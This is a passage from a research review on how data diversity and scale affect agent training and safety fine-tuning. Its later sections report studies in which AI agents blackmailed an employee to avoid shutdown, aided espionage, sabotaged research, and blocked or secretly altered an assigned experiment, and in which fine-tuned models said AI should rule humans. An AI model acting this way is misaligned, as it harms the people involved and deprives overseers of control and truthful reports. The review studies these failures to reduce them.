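These extra tasks have the same instruction and the same solver, yet they helped more than new instructions did. One explanation is that the solver can use the exact identifiers of the records it needs, while the agent has to find them. A student that sees an instruction with only one database might learn details that happen to work there. Training on several databases would encourage it to learn how to search. This result conflicts with *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and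 colleagues, 2026), which found that new starting states add little.

Distractor data also helped when there were many tasks. Results were much better with D at 4 than at 1 or 2. The student may have learned to check which record an instruction refers to, a skill it hardly needs when the database contains only one mug.

Varied details may help with simpler tool use too. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generated 1,793 examples, using diversity scores to vary the wording of requests and the values passed to functions, such as city names and stock symbols. A student model trained on these examples scored 85.2% on a set of function-calling tests. Students trained on samples of the same size from two existing datasets, ToolACE and APIGen, scored 77.8% and 77.1%. Variety may not explain the whole difference,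 because the new dataset also included wrong functions chosen to look relevant, and the three datasets came from different pipelines.

### A formula for the results

Szot and colleagues combined their results in a formula, fitted separately for each size of student:

predicted score = σ(c₀ + c_A × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T × log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. The first factor is the ceiling, which rises with the number of apps, databases and batches of data. The second factor approaches 1 as the number of instructions per app grows, so T determines how close the student gets to the ceiling.

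For the 9-billion-parameter student, c₀ is −0.25, c_A is 0.236, b₀ is −0.41, b_T is 0.495 and ν is 1.46. Suppose there are 64 apps with 64 instructions each, one database per instruction and two batches of data. Then A × S × D is 128 and its base-2 logarithm is 7, so the ceiling is σ(1.40), or 0.80. The second factor is σ(2.56)^1.46, or 0.90. Multiplying the two gives a predicted score of 0.72. The table gives the predictions for other budgets with the same S and D.

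| Tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The formula reproduces the reversal. With eight apps, the student is close to its ceiling of 0.67 at 4,096 tasks, and doubling the number of tasks adds almost nothing. With 64 apps, the ceiling is higher, but eight instructions per app are too few for the student to get near it.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of training runs that used the most computation, then predicted the scores of those runs. Some of these runs used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. The simpler formula predicts the same score for any two datasets with the same number of tasks, so its larger error is good evidence that the composition of the dataset matters.

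The formula can't show whether A, S or D matters most, because it multiplies them together. It predicts the same ceiling for 16 apps with four databases per instruction as for 64 apps with one. The low error doesn't prove this equality, which the formula assumes. Szot and colleagues also caution that they validated the formula on only one pipeline.

### Two ways to spend 32,768 tasks

The researchers then compared two datasets of equal size, one with more instructions and the other with more apps and databases.

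| | More instructions | More apps and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Apps (A) | 32 | 64 |
| Instructions per app (T) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per instruction (S) | 1 | 4 |
| Batches of data (D) | 2 | 4 |
| Total tasks | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Different instructions | 32,768 | 8,192 |

The evaluation also included the benchmarks ASTRA-Bench, which tests personal-assistant tasks, and BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate with more instructions, followed by the rate with more apps and databases.

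| Test | 4B student | 9B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 38.4% → 45.0% | 53.0% → 56.2% | 73.8% → 74.1% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.1% → 72.3% | 74.2% → 75.5% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| BFCL | 44.9% → 48.8% | 47.5% → 49.9% | 59.6% → 61.5% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 51.3% → 56.0% | 56.0% → 63.0% | 64.0% → 68.0% |

The second dataset did better in all twelve comparisons, despite having only a quarter as many different instructions. The average gain was about 2.5 percentage points on the three outside benchmarks and about 5 points on the new SynthAPI apps.

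The comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because the second dataset also has twice as many batches of data in each database. Harder tasks may account for some of the gain. For the 9-billion-parameter student, the formula predicts a score of 0.75 for the first dataset and 0.83 for the second, or 0.81 if the second had kept D at 2. Distractors would then account for about a quarter of the predicted gain, but this estimate assumes that doubling D has the same effect as doubling A or S. A direct test would change one control at a time at this budget.

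More data from the same apps still helped. Szot and colleagues trained another set of students on everything they had generated, with 14 times as many tasks from the same 64 apps, for up to four passes. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the 4-billion-parameter student rose from 45.0% to 66.4% and the 9-billion-parameter student from 56.2% to 77.0%. These gains are far larger than the difference between the two recipes. On the other tests, the changes were small, ranging from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3.7.

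### A large dataset that lowered scores

For comparison, the researchers used Nemotron-Agentic, an NVIDIA dataset of about 335,000 demonstrations in which a language model simulated the tools. Student models trained on all of it scored lower than they had before training in five of eight settings.

| Test | 4B, before → after | 9B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 14.7% → 17.5% | 26.4% → 20.8% |
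| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 54.4% | 71.8% → 67.7% |
| BFCL | 27.3% → 15.9% | 39.3% → 39.7% |
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3% → 1.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% |

The fall on AppWorld is doubtful. *Simulate to Generalize* reports the same 20.8% for the 9-billion-parameter student trained on Nemotron data, but a starting score of only 15.4%, which would make the change a rise. The fall from 1.5% to 0.5% on the new SynthAPI apps is tiny, since the student could do almost none of those tasks before or after training. The decline on BFCL is harder to dismiss than either of these.

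Szot and colleagues attribute the poor results to short, relatively simple tasks. AppWorld tasks require an average of 45 function calls, so a student could train on many types of short task without practising how to keep track of a long one. Training on SimSAT, which includes long tasks, raised the same 9-billion-parameter student's score to 65.4% on AppWorld's harder tasks, with less than a tenth as many tokens as the Nemotron data. But nearly half of SimSAT's demonstrations were also in the Python format AppWorld uses, and nobody matched the two datasets for length, format or number of task types.

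## Reinforcement learning agents: new worlds, new tasks or more attempts

The students in the SynthAPI experiments copied a stronger model's demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task itself and learns from the score, so a developer can also spend the budget on more attempts at the same tasks. To compare the options, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on maths problems, software repairs, websites and apps.

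### Counting environments, tasks and attempts

Two environments count as different only if they differ in their tools, the types of record they store, the way they respond to actions or the way they check success. A task is an instruction for the agent to carry out. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also distinguishes tasks from environments, defining task scaling as adding tasks while the environment stays fixed. The number of attempts is the average number of times the student tries each task-environment pair.

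The researchers distinguish three levels of change.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The starting state or random seed | A new bug report for the same code repository |
| Structure | The tools, record types, responses or checker | A Python tool that remembers variables between calls instead of forgetting them |
| World | The underlying repository, app or website | A repository that the student has never seen |

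An environment counts as new only if it differs in more than content. This rule removes many near-duplicates. For example, a generator produced 2,048 environments in the maths domain, but only 256 had different structures.

Removing near-duplicates also reduces the number of tasks. Of 10,240 tasks, 8,460 remained after the researchers removed those with very similar embeddings, and 6,120 remained when they instead compared the sequence of tools each solution needs. Three people judged whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills. Their majority verdict agreed with the tool sequences for 87% of pairs and with the embeddings for 80%. Tool sequences are therefore the better guide to the number of kinds of task, although the choice of rule hardly changed the results below.

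### What the exponents mean

He and colleagues turn the success rate into a loss, −ln(success rate), so 20% becomes 1.61 and 50% becomes 0.69. They then fit a power law:

loss = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The rest of the loss is reducible, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as D grows. Making D 32 times as large multiplies the reducible loss by 32^(−α).

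| What increases | Exponent | Cut from doubling | Cut from 32 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 78% |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% | 62% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% | 56% to 61% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 32% |
| Content alone | 0.07 | 5% | 22% |

If a student starts with a 20% success rate and L∞ is 0.10 (the value for maths), a 78% cut would raise the success rate to 65% and a 22% cut to 28%. Real gains should be smaller, because the full formula has separate terms for environments, tasks and attempts, and adding worlds shrinks only the environment term. The 78% is also an extrapolation, because no experiment used more than 11 worlds.

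The rows come from different domains, too. The exponents for worlds and structures combine results from software, apps and websites, while the one for content comes only from maths. The maths domain has a single world, a Python tool, and its exponent for structures was 0.41. The researchers suggest that structure matters more when there are no new worlds to learn from.

The low exponent for attempts partly reflects the training method. The student normally attempts a task eight times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the student learns nothing from the group. A student that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one success in 57% of groups of eight and 97% of groups of 32, so extra attempts can make a hard task useful. If the student succeeds half the time, a group of eight almost always has both successes and failures, and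 more attempts mainly make the average more precise.

Extra attempts also use more computation. When every run had the same amount of computation, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07, the same as for content.

### How reliable are the exponents?

Environments had the highest exponent and attempts the lowest in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain. The values varied, with the exponent for environments ranging from 0.35 to 0.46, and He et al. claim only that the order is general.

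Some success rates in the same paper are hard to reconcile with even the approximate values. In a preliminary test on maths, the 8-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Change | Measured success | Success predicted by the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 environments | 28.1% → 31.2% | 47% |
| 2,600 to 10,200 tasks | 27.9% → 30.9% | 40% |
| 2 to 8 attempts | 25.4% → 30.6% | 30% |

The predictions use the maths exponents and an L∞ of 0.10, and only the prediction for attempts is close. Quadrupling the attempts also helped more here than quadrupling the environments or the tasks. That may be because two attempts are too few for a useful average, so the test doesn't overturn the order. But it suggests that the benefits of adding environments and tasks may be much smaller than the exponents imply.

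### Moving a fixed budget from one world to eight

In a more direct test, which needs no formula, He et al. gave every student 64 environments and the same amount of training, and varied only the number of worlds the environments came from.

| Worlds × structures per world | Software | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
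| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

Each increase in the number of worlds helped, although going from four to eight added only 0.9 points on software. The fitted exponents imply a slowdown like this, because doubling the number of worlds halves the number of structures in each, and losing structures hurts performance more as they become scarce.

The software result is the most convincing because none of the 12 test repositories appeared in training. The website test used the same five sites as training, so a student trained on four of them had already practised on most of the test sites. Training also covered eight of AppWorld's nine apps, so at most one app in that test was new.

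New structures also help, but they can run out. The researchers' generators combine four types of feature, which have 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, so they can make at most 4 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 384 structures before someone has to design new parts. A maths student trained on 16 environments that covered every option scored 27.8%. The score rose to 31.6% with 48 environments that covered every pair of options, and to 34.5% with 256 environments, so the student still learned from new combinations of familiar parts.

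To check the effect of near-duplicates, the researchers replaced the number of maths environments with an effective number. This lowered the exponent from 0.41 to 0.37 or 0.36, depending on the version, but it was still well above the exponent for tasks.

### The value of a synthetic item

To compare synthetic and real data, He and colleagues use a discount, κ (kappa):

loss = f(real items + κ × synthetic items)

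Here f is the fitted curve for the type of item. Suppose a student trained on 100 real and 100 synthetic environments does as well as the curve predicts for 171 real ones. The 100 synthetic environments are then worth 71 real ones, so κ is 0.71.

They measured the discounts with equal numbers of real and synthetic items. They also increased the ratio of synthetic to real items until the success rate fell 5% below the rate with real data alone.

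| Synthetic item | Discount at equal amounts | Ratio with the highest success | Ratio at which success is 5% below real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The researchers attribute the differences to how strictly something outside the generator checks each item. A synthetic environment is a program, so an interpreter runs its code at every step and exposes many errors. A synthetic task has a checker for the answer, but nothing stops the tasks from becoming easier or stranger. Synthetic attempts come from the model's own behaviour and can reinforce its habits. Consistent with this, synthetic attempts drifted from the real data fastest as their share grew, and synthetic environments drifted most slowly.

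These figures all come from one model and the maths domain. The "real" data there seems to be a reference set rather than material that people wrote, because the paper describes the maths training problems as synthetic and a generator produced the 256 environments. Another table gives 4.0 as the ratio at which success with synthetic tasks drops to the level of real data alone, but these figures put it 5% below that level already at 3.4, so one of the ratios must be wrong.

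### When costs reverse the advice

He and colleagues combined the exponents, discounts and costs into a recipe for dividing a budget. They tested it on the 14-billion-parameter model with four times the computation of any run they had used to fit it. The recipe predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. Putting almost the whole budget into attempts gave 42.9%, while a recipe that treated all data as interchangeable gave 47.3%.

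The recipe called for 500 environments, but only 384 structures were available, so the researchers made the other 116 by placing existing structures in new worlds. This departure from the recipe may have raised the score, because the researchers estimate that new worlds are the most valuable addition.

The best choice also depends on prices. A synthetic environment cost $4.10 and a synthetic task $0.18. In domains such as software, where new structures and new tasks have similar exponents, tasks are the better purchase. New worlds have the highest exponent, but they are no longer the best purchase once they cost about $40 each, and the researchers think a code repository with working tests probably costs more than that.

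Running the agent also takes time. Checking one attempt takes an average of 41 seconds in software and 0.4 seconds in maths. Once the researchers included this time, the recipe for software increased the number of environments and the number of tasks at almost the same rate.

### Do new starting databases help?

He et al. found that new content adds very little. By their definition, a new starting database is only new content, because it does not change the tools, the record types or the checker. But Szot et al. got better results from large training sets when each instruction had four starting databases instead of one.

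The extra databases replaced new instructions, which makes the conflict sharper than it looks. Going from 8,192 instructions with one database each to 2,048 with four means a quarter as many tasks and four times as much content. With an exponent of 0.26 for tasks and 0.07 for content, the task part of the loss should rise by 43% and the content part should fall by 9%. The exchange could then reduce the total loss only if the content part was nearly five times as large as the task part.

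The most likely explanation is that content matters more when an agent has to search for information. The 0.07 comes from changing random seeds in the maths domain, where the problem is in the prompt and the agent uses Python mainly to calculate. A SynthAPI agent has to find the right records in a database that typically has 59 rows even before the generator adds distractors. Szot and colleagues credit the gain to practice at solving the same task with different data. If they are right, the exponent for content would be higher in apps than in maths.

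He et al. also use the term "content" inconsistently. They give a new maths problem and a new bug report as examples of content, but elsewhere they count both as new tasks, which have a much higher exponent. The exponent of 0.07 therefore applies to new seeds, not to everything they call content.

The training method may also matter. Each SynthAPI task had one demonstration, so the student saw only one route through each database. In reinforcement learning, the student tries each task several times and may take a different route each time, which could supply some of the variety that extra databases provide.

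Some content can still help in reinforcement learning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details to what an agent reads during reinforcement learning improved its results in environments it had not trained in. Those details resemble SynthAPI's distractors more than its extra databases, so the result is only indirect evidence. SynthAPI's tasks come with automatic checkers, so someone could repeat the database comparison with reinforcement learning to test whether the training method explains the difference.

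### Agent World Model

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, the pipeline behind the environment discount of 0.71. A language model expands 100 popular website names into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, it writes ten tasks, a database and an average of 35 tools. The developers put the cost of an environment at about $0.57, a seventh of the price in the budget recipe. Removing structural duplicates raises the cost of each remaining environment, which may explain part of the gap.

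Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 10, 100 and 526 of these environments. With 10, it performed much worse than before training. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. As in most tests of this kind, the number of tasks probably grew with the number of environments.

An 8-billion-parameter student model trained on the 526 environments improved from 53.8% to 65.9% on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Most of the improvement came from tasks that needed few tool calls, where its score rose from 53.6% to 80.3%. On tasks that needed the most tool calls, its score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%.

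The quality of the environments mattered too. The researchers trained another student on the same tasks and tools, but with tool responses made up by a language model instead of produced by running code. This student scored 52.5%, slightly below the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the 1,000 environments really differed from one another. A diversity score based on embeddings stayed about the same as they added environments, while the number of topics kept growing. No two environments had a function in common in their code, and their tool names hardly overlapped.

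These checks rule out copied code, but not repeated procedures. One app might have a tool for cancelling an order and another a tool for cancelling a booking. The code and names would differ, but in both apps the agent would find a record, check its status and change it. A stable embedding score is also weak evidence, because some of these scores barely change when there is more repetition. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have done little work on evaluating the diversity of environments, so better checks may take time.

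### Other evidence on the number of environments

In *Agent-World*, the gains were large from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, but smaller from 500 to 1,978. *EnvFactory* suggests that such a slowdown may happen because later environments repeat the tool logic of earlier ones. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps through their screens, reports steady improvement from 240 to 969 environments. It tested the agents in 149 environments generated by the same method, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on real apps.

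None of these experiments counts worlds separately from structures, but software has enough repositories to do so. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a training set drawn from more than 5,000 real repositories, whereas the exponent for worlds was estimated from 11. Varying the number of training repositories up to 5,000 could show whether the benefit of new worlds continues or levels off.

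Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, ran a fixed-budget comparison with four coding environments:

- In induction, the student writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes a program produce a given output.
- In deduction, it predicts a program's output without running it.
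- In fuzzing, it finds a valid input that makes a test fail.

One copy of the student model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. The second copy did better on maths benchmarks, which neither had trained for. On coding benchmarks, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts.

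The coding benchmarks ask for complete programs, as induction does. The student trained in four environments therefore had only a quarter as much directly relevant practice as the student trained on induction alone, but it nearly matched that student's results. Sancaktar and colleagues also saw the induction-only student get better at easy coding problems and worse at medium ones, which training in four environments avoided. Adding problems of a familiar type had less effect. When they increased a set of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, the results hardly changed.

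Variety may not fully explain the better maths scores. Deduction problems require the student to work through a calculation step by step, much as maths problems do, so the deduction environment alone might have produced much of the gain. Training a student only on 20,000 deduction problems would provide the missing comparison.

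## Safety training on thousands of similar ethical dilemmas

Safety training aims to change how a model behaves, not what it can do. A model that blackmails someone is able to refrain, and its developer wants it to refrain even in situations that aren't in the training data. The developer can easily generate thousands of situations in which the right choice is to refuse. The model may learn from these either to behave well in general or only to refuse in similar situations.

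The best-documented case began with tests staged in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one test, an AI agent learns from a fictional organisation's email that it is about to be shut down and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that only a harmful act would achieve the agent's goal. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, although Fortune (2025) reported that they would normally refuse harmful requests.

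### Ten thousand correct refusals

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The paper attributes the problem mostly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 was chat conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

The researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training on scenarios that resembled the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts (30 million tokens), after another model had checked that the AI behaved properly in each. Across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of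 misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. They generated the new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The AI refused to misbehave in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasons at greater length in the new one. In one new answer, it points out that altering performance data would falsify records, objects that the comparison behind the data is unfair, and decides to raise the problem through the proper channels.

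Training on the best of these sets lowered the misbehaviour rate to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it further, to about 1%. More near-duplicates therefore helped on tests that closely resembled the training data.

Training on the imitation scenarios did not improve the experimental models' results on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. The two released models differ in other ways too, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

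### Giving advice instead of acting

The researchers then tried data that looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to pick a threshold, discusses an earlier accident that cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

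Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios. The student trained on them also had the best overall result on the wider audit.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Imitation scenarios, correct refusals | 15% |
| Imitation scenarios, refusals with reasons | about 3% |
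| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice conversations without the final rewrite | 19% |

It would be easy to conclude that the advice data worked because its situations were more varied. However, it also had a different format and gave the AI a different role, and its answers went through a more elaborate process. Claude wrote each scenario and revised it. It then drafted an answer, and finally rewrote that answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. (The constitution is a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave.)

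The last row of the table isolates one of these causes, the quality of the answers. Without the final rewrite, the student misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Leaving out the revision of the scenarios raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. So the scenarios helped little without good answers. The study can't show how much variety contributed, because nobody counted the kinds of dilemma in either dataset or varied that number while keeping the quality of the answers the same.

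The role of the reasons is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested a tiny version of the idea by training a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, then checking whether it did the same with other questions. It boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer opened with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer.

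But an opening filler sentence that only called the question one of a larger set of problems raised the figure to 62.5%. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and the researchers have no explanation for any of these effects. Adding reasons may therefore help partly because it changes the form of the answer.

### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text without demonstrations for the student to copy. Some of it discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts or podcast transcripts, and some was fiction about AI systems that behave well. They then used ordinary data to teach the models to chat. A large mixture of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

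To avoid repetitive documents, they had Claude list about a hundred document types, divide these into several thousand subtypes, and write a few documents for each. Blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The larger collections also contained somewhat different mixtures of documents, so the extra text may have helped by adding new kinds of document, repeating the same points in new forms, or both. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

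Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. New scenarios still expose failures. In one from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 and hid what it had done in 11. The researchers refined the scenario using these two models, so the rates don't indicate how often either would misbehave in ordinary use.

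### Unused tools and varied system prompts

One experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It used reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying with one. The requests covered many topics, but most came with no system prompt or only a short one.

The researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added definitions of tools that were never useful for the request, along with longer, more varied system prompts. A system prompt might describe a situation in which helping would be acceptable. When they mixed these environments with the originals, the model improved faster on the staged tests. They call the gain small but significant.

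The user requests stayed the same, so they can't explain the gain. But the experiment changed more than variety. The staged tests give the model tools, so adding tool definitions made the training data more like the tests. A system prompt that appears to justify a harmful request also makes the decision harder. The experiment added tool definitions and system prompts together, so their separate effects are unknown.

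Other evidence also suggests that such details affect where a learned behaviour appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour apparently depended partly on its name.

System prompts can have a similar effect. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each with a single system prompt, to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. They then tested each model with other prompts. A habit spread widely if the training prompt kept the model close to its normal state, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. The further the prompt moved the model from that state, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two original models. No model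 was trained on a mixture of prompts, so the study doesn't show whether variety itself makes a habit spread.

### When more examples of one kind spread a behaviour

The strongest evidence for near-duplicates comes from training that makes models worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answer to a programming request contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should rule over humans.

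They also trained models on smaller sets, repeating the examples to keep the length of training equal. A set of 500 examples, for instance, needs 12 passes to match one pass through 6,000. The models trained on fewer unique examples gave fewer harmful answers to the unrelated questions. Every example called for the same behaviour, so adding more unique examples made that behaviour spread further.

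A likely reason is that a student can memorise 500 programs without learning what they have in common, just as students in the biography experiment memorised individual biographies but couldn't use the facts in them. The larger set had more examples of the same kind, and their programs and flaws were also more varied.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the better a model fitted a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, the more its harmful behaviour usually spread. However, some examples of the same kind matter much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate of misbehaviour by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which were removed.

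The spread also has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far test questions were from the training data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Training examples written as code also caused 52.5% less misbehaviour on general questions, on average, than examples with the same content written as advice.

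In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) at a time. The harmful behaviour spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. If safe behaviour spreads in the same way, thousands of dilemmas set in different companies would add little breadth, because the AI's task is the same in all of them.

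Safe behaviour may spread more easily, though. When Askin and colleagues retrained the harmful models on good answers, almost any single combination brought misbehaviour close to zero, whichever task had caused it. This fits Anthropic's result, in which training a model to give advice improved its behaviour in a very different task. But such repairs can look more complete than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to restore a model's behaviour almost at once, although differences in answer length explained most of the effect.

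### Training good behaviour in one subject

OpenAI has tested the spread of good behaviour on a larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. They trained one model with these conversations in place of 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data, and another for the same amount on the usual data alone. The model trained on the conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

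Another model's 5% came entirely from conversations about health. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Broad improvement therefore did not require varied topics. The health conversations may still have called for many traits, and the researchers did not test how the results change with the number of traits or conversations.

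To test whether the conversations were enough by themselves, the researchers trained another model on the multi-subject conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. As with Anthropic's advice data, training on the same situations had very different results depending on what the training encouraged.

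The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. The extra refusals explain only part of its gain, since it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

A small comparison gives some direct support for variety when the number of examples is fixed. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares two ways of choosing safety examples to add during fine-tuning: at random, or to cover different categories. With 150 examples, the harmfulness score was 1.48 for the random set and 1.32 for the selected one, compared with 2.37 without safety data. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53. Selecting for coverage lowered the score at both sizes, but going from 150 to 1,000 examples lowered it far more. A larger random sample also tends to include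 more categories, which may be why the advantage of selecting for coverage shrank.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied training data helped guard models, which monitor other models for misbehaviour, detect some unfamiliar failures but not others.

### Rules the student never practises

No dataset can demonstrate every behaviour a developer wants, so the hardest test is whether a model learns a kind of behaviour that the dataset leaves out. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business with a charter of seven rules. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned the models on examples that required only five of the rules.

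The models learned those five rules perfectly, but so did models that had never read about the charter. On the other two rules, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when documents that only described the two rules replaced those that demonstrated them.

In another experiment, the same ship satisfied both the charter and the aim of making a profit in every fine-tuning example. After 8,192 of these examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time when the two aims conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the better choice was the more profitable ship, compliance fell to 13%. The thousands of remaining examples couldn't offset them because none showed which aim should take priority.

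A developer could try to cover more kinds of behaviour by writing examples for many different values, but a list of differently worded values may not contain many different behaviours. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

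## How to test whether new data teaches new skills

A developer with 1,000 original maths problems can generate 50 variants of each and end up with 51,000 examples. To find out whether the variants teach a model anything new, the developer has to train several copies of the model that differ only in their training data, then test them on kinds of problem that were not in that data.

### A plan for 1,000 originals and 50,000 variants

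Suppose the originals cover 20 kinds, with 50 problems of each, and the developer sorted them by method of solution rather than by topic. The developer lists 200 more kinds and picks 20 of these at random as held-out kinds. Three copies of the student then train on different data:

| Arm | Training data | Different examples of each original kind |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated originals | The 1,000 originals, 51 times over | 50 |
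| Variants | The originals and 50,000 variants | 2,550 |
| More kinds | The originals and 50,000 generated problems, spread evenly over 200 kinds | 300 |

Every student trains for 510 steps of 100 examples each. Without the arm that repeats the originals, the developer might compare training on 51,000 examples with a single pass through 1,000, and the larger set could produce a better student just because it gives 51 times as many steps. The other two arms form a fixed-budget comparison, like the one in which Wang and colleagues varied the number of GSM8K seeds.

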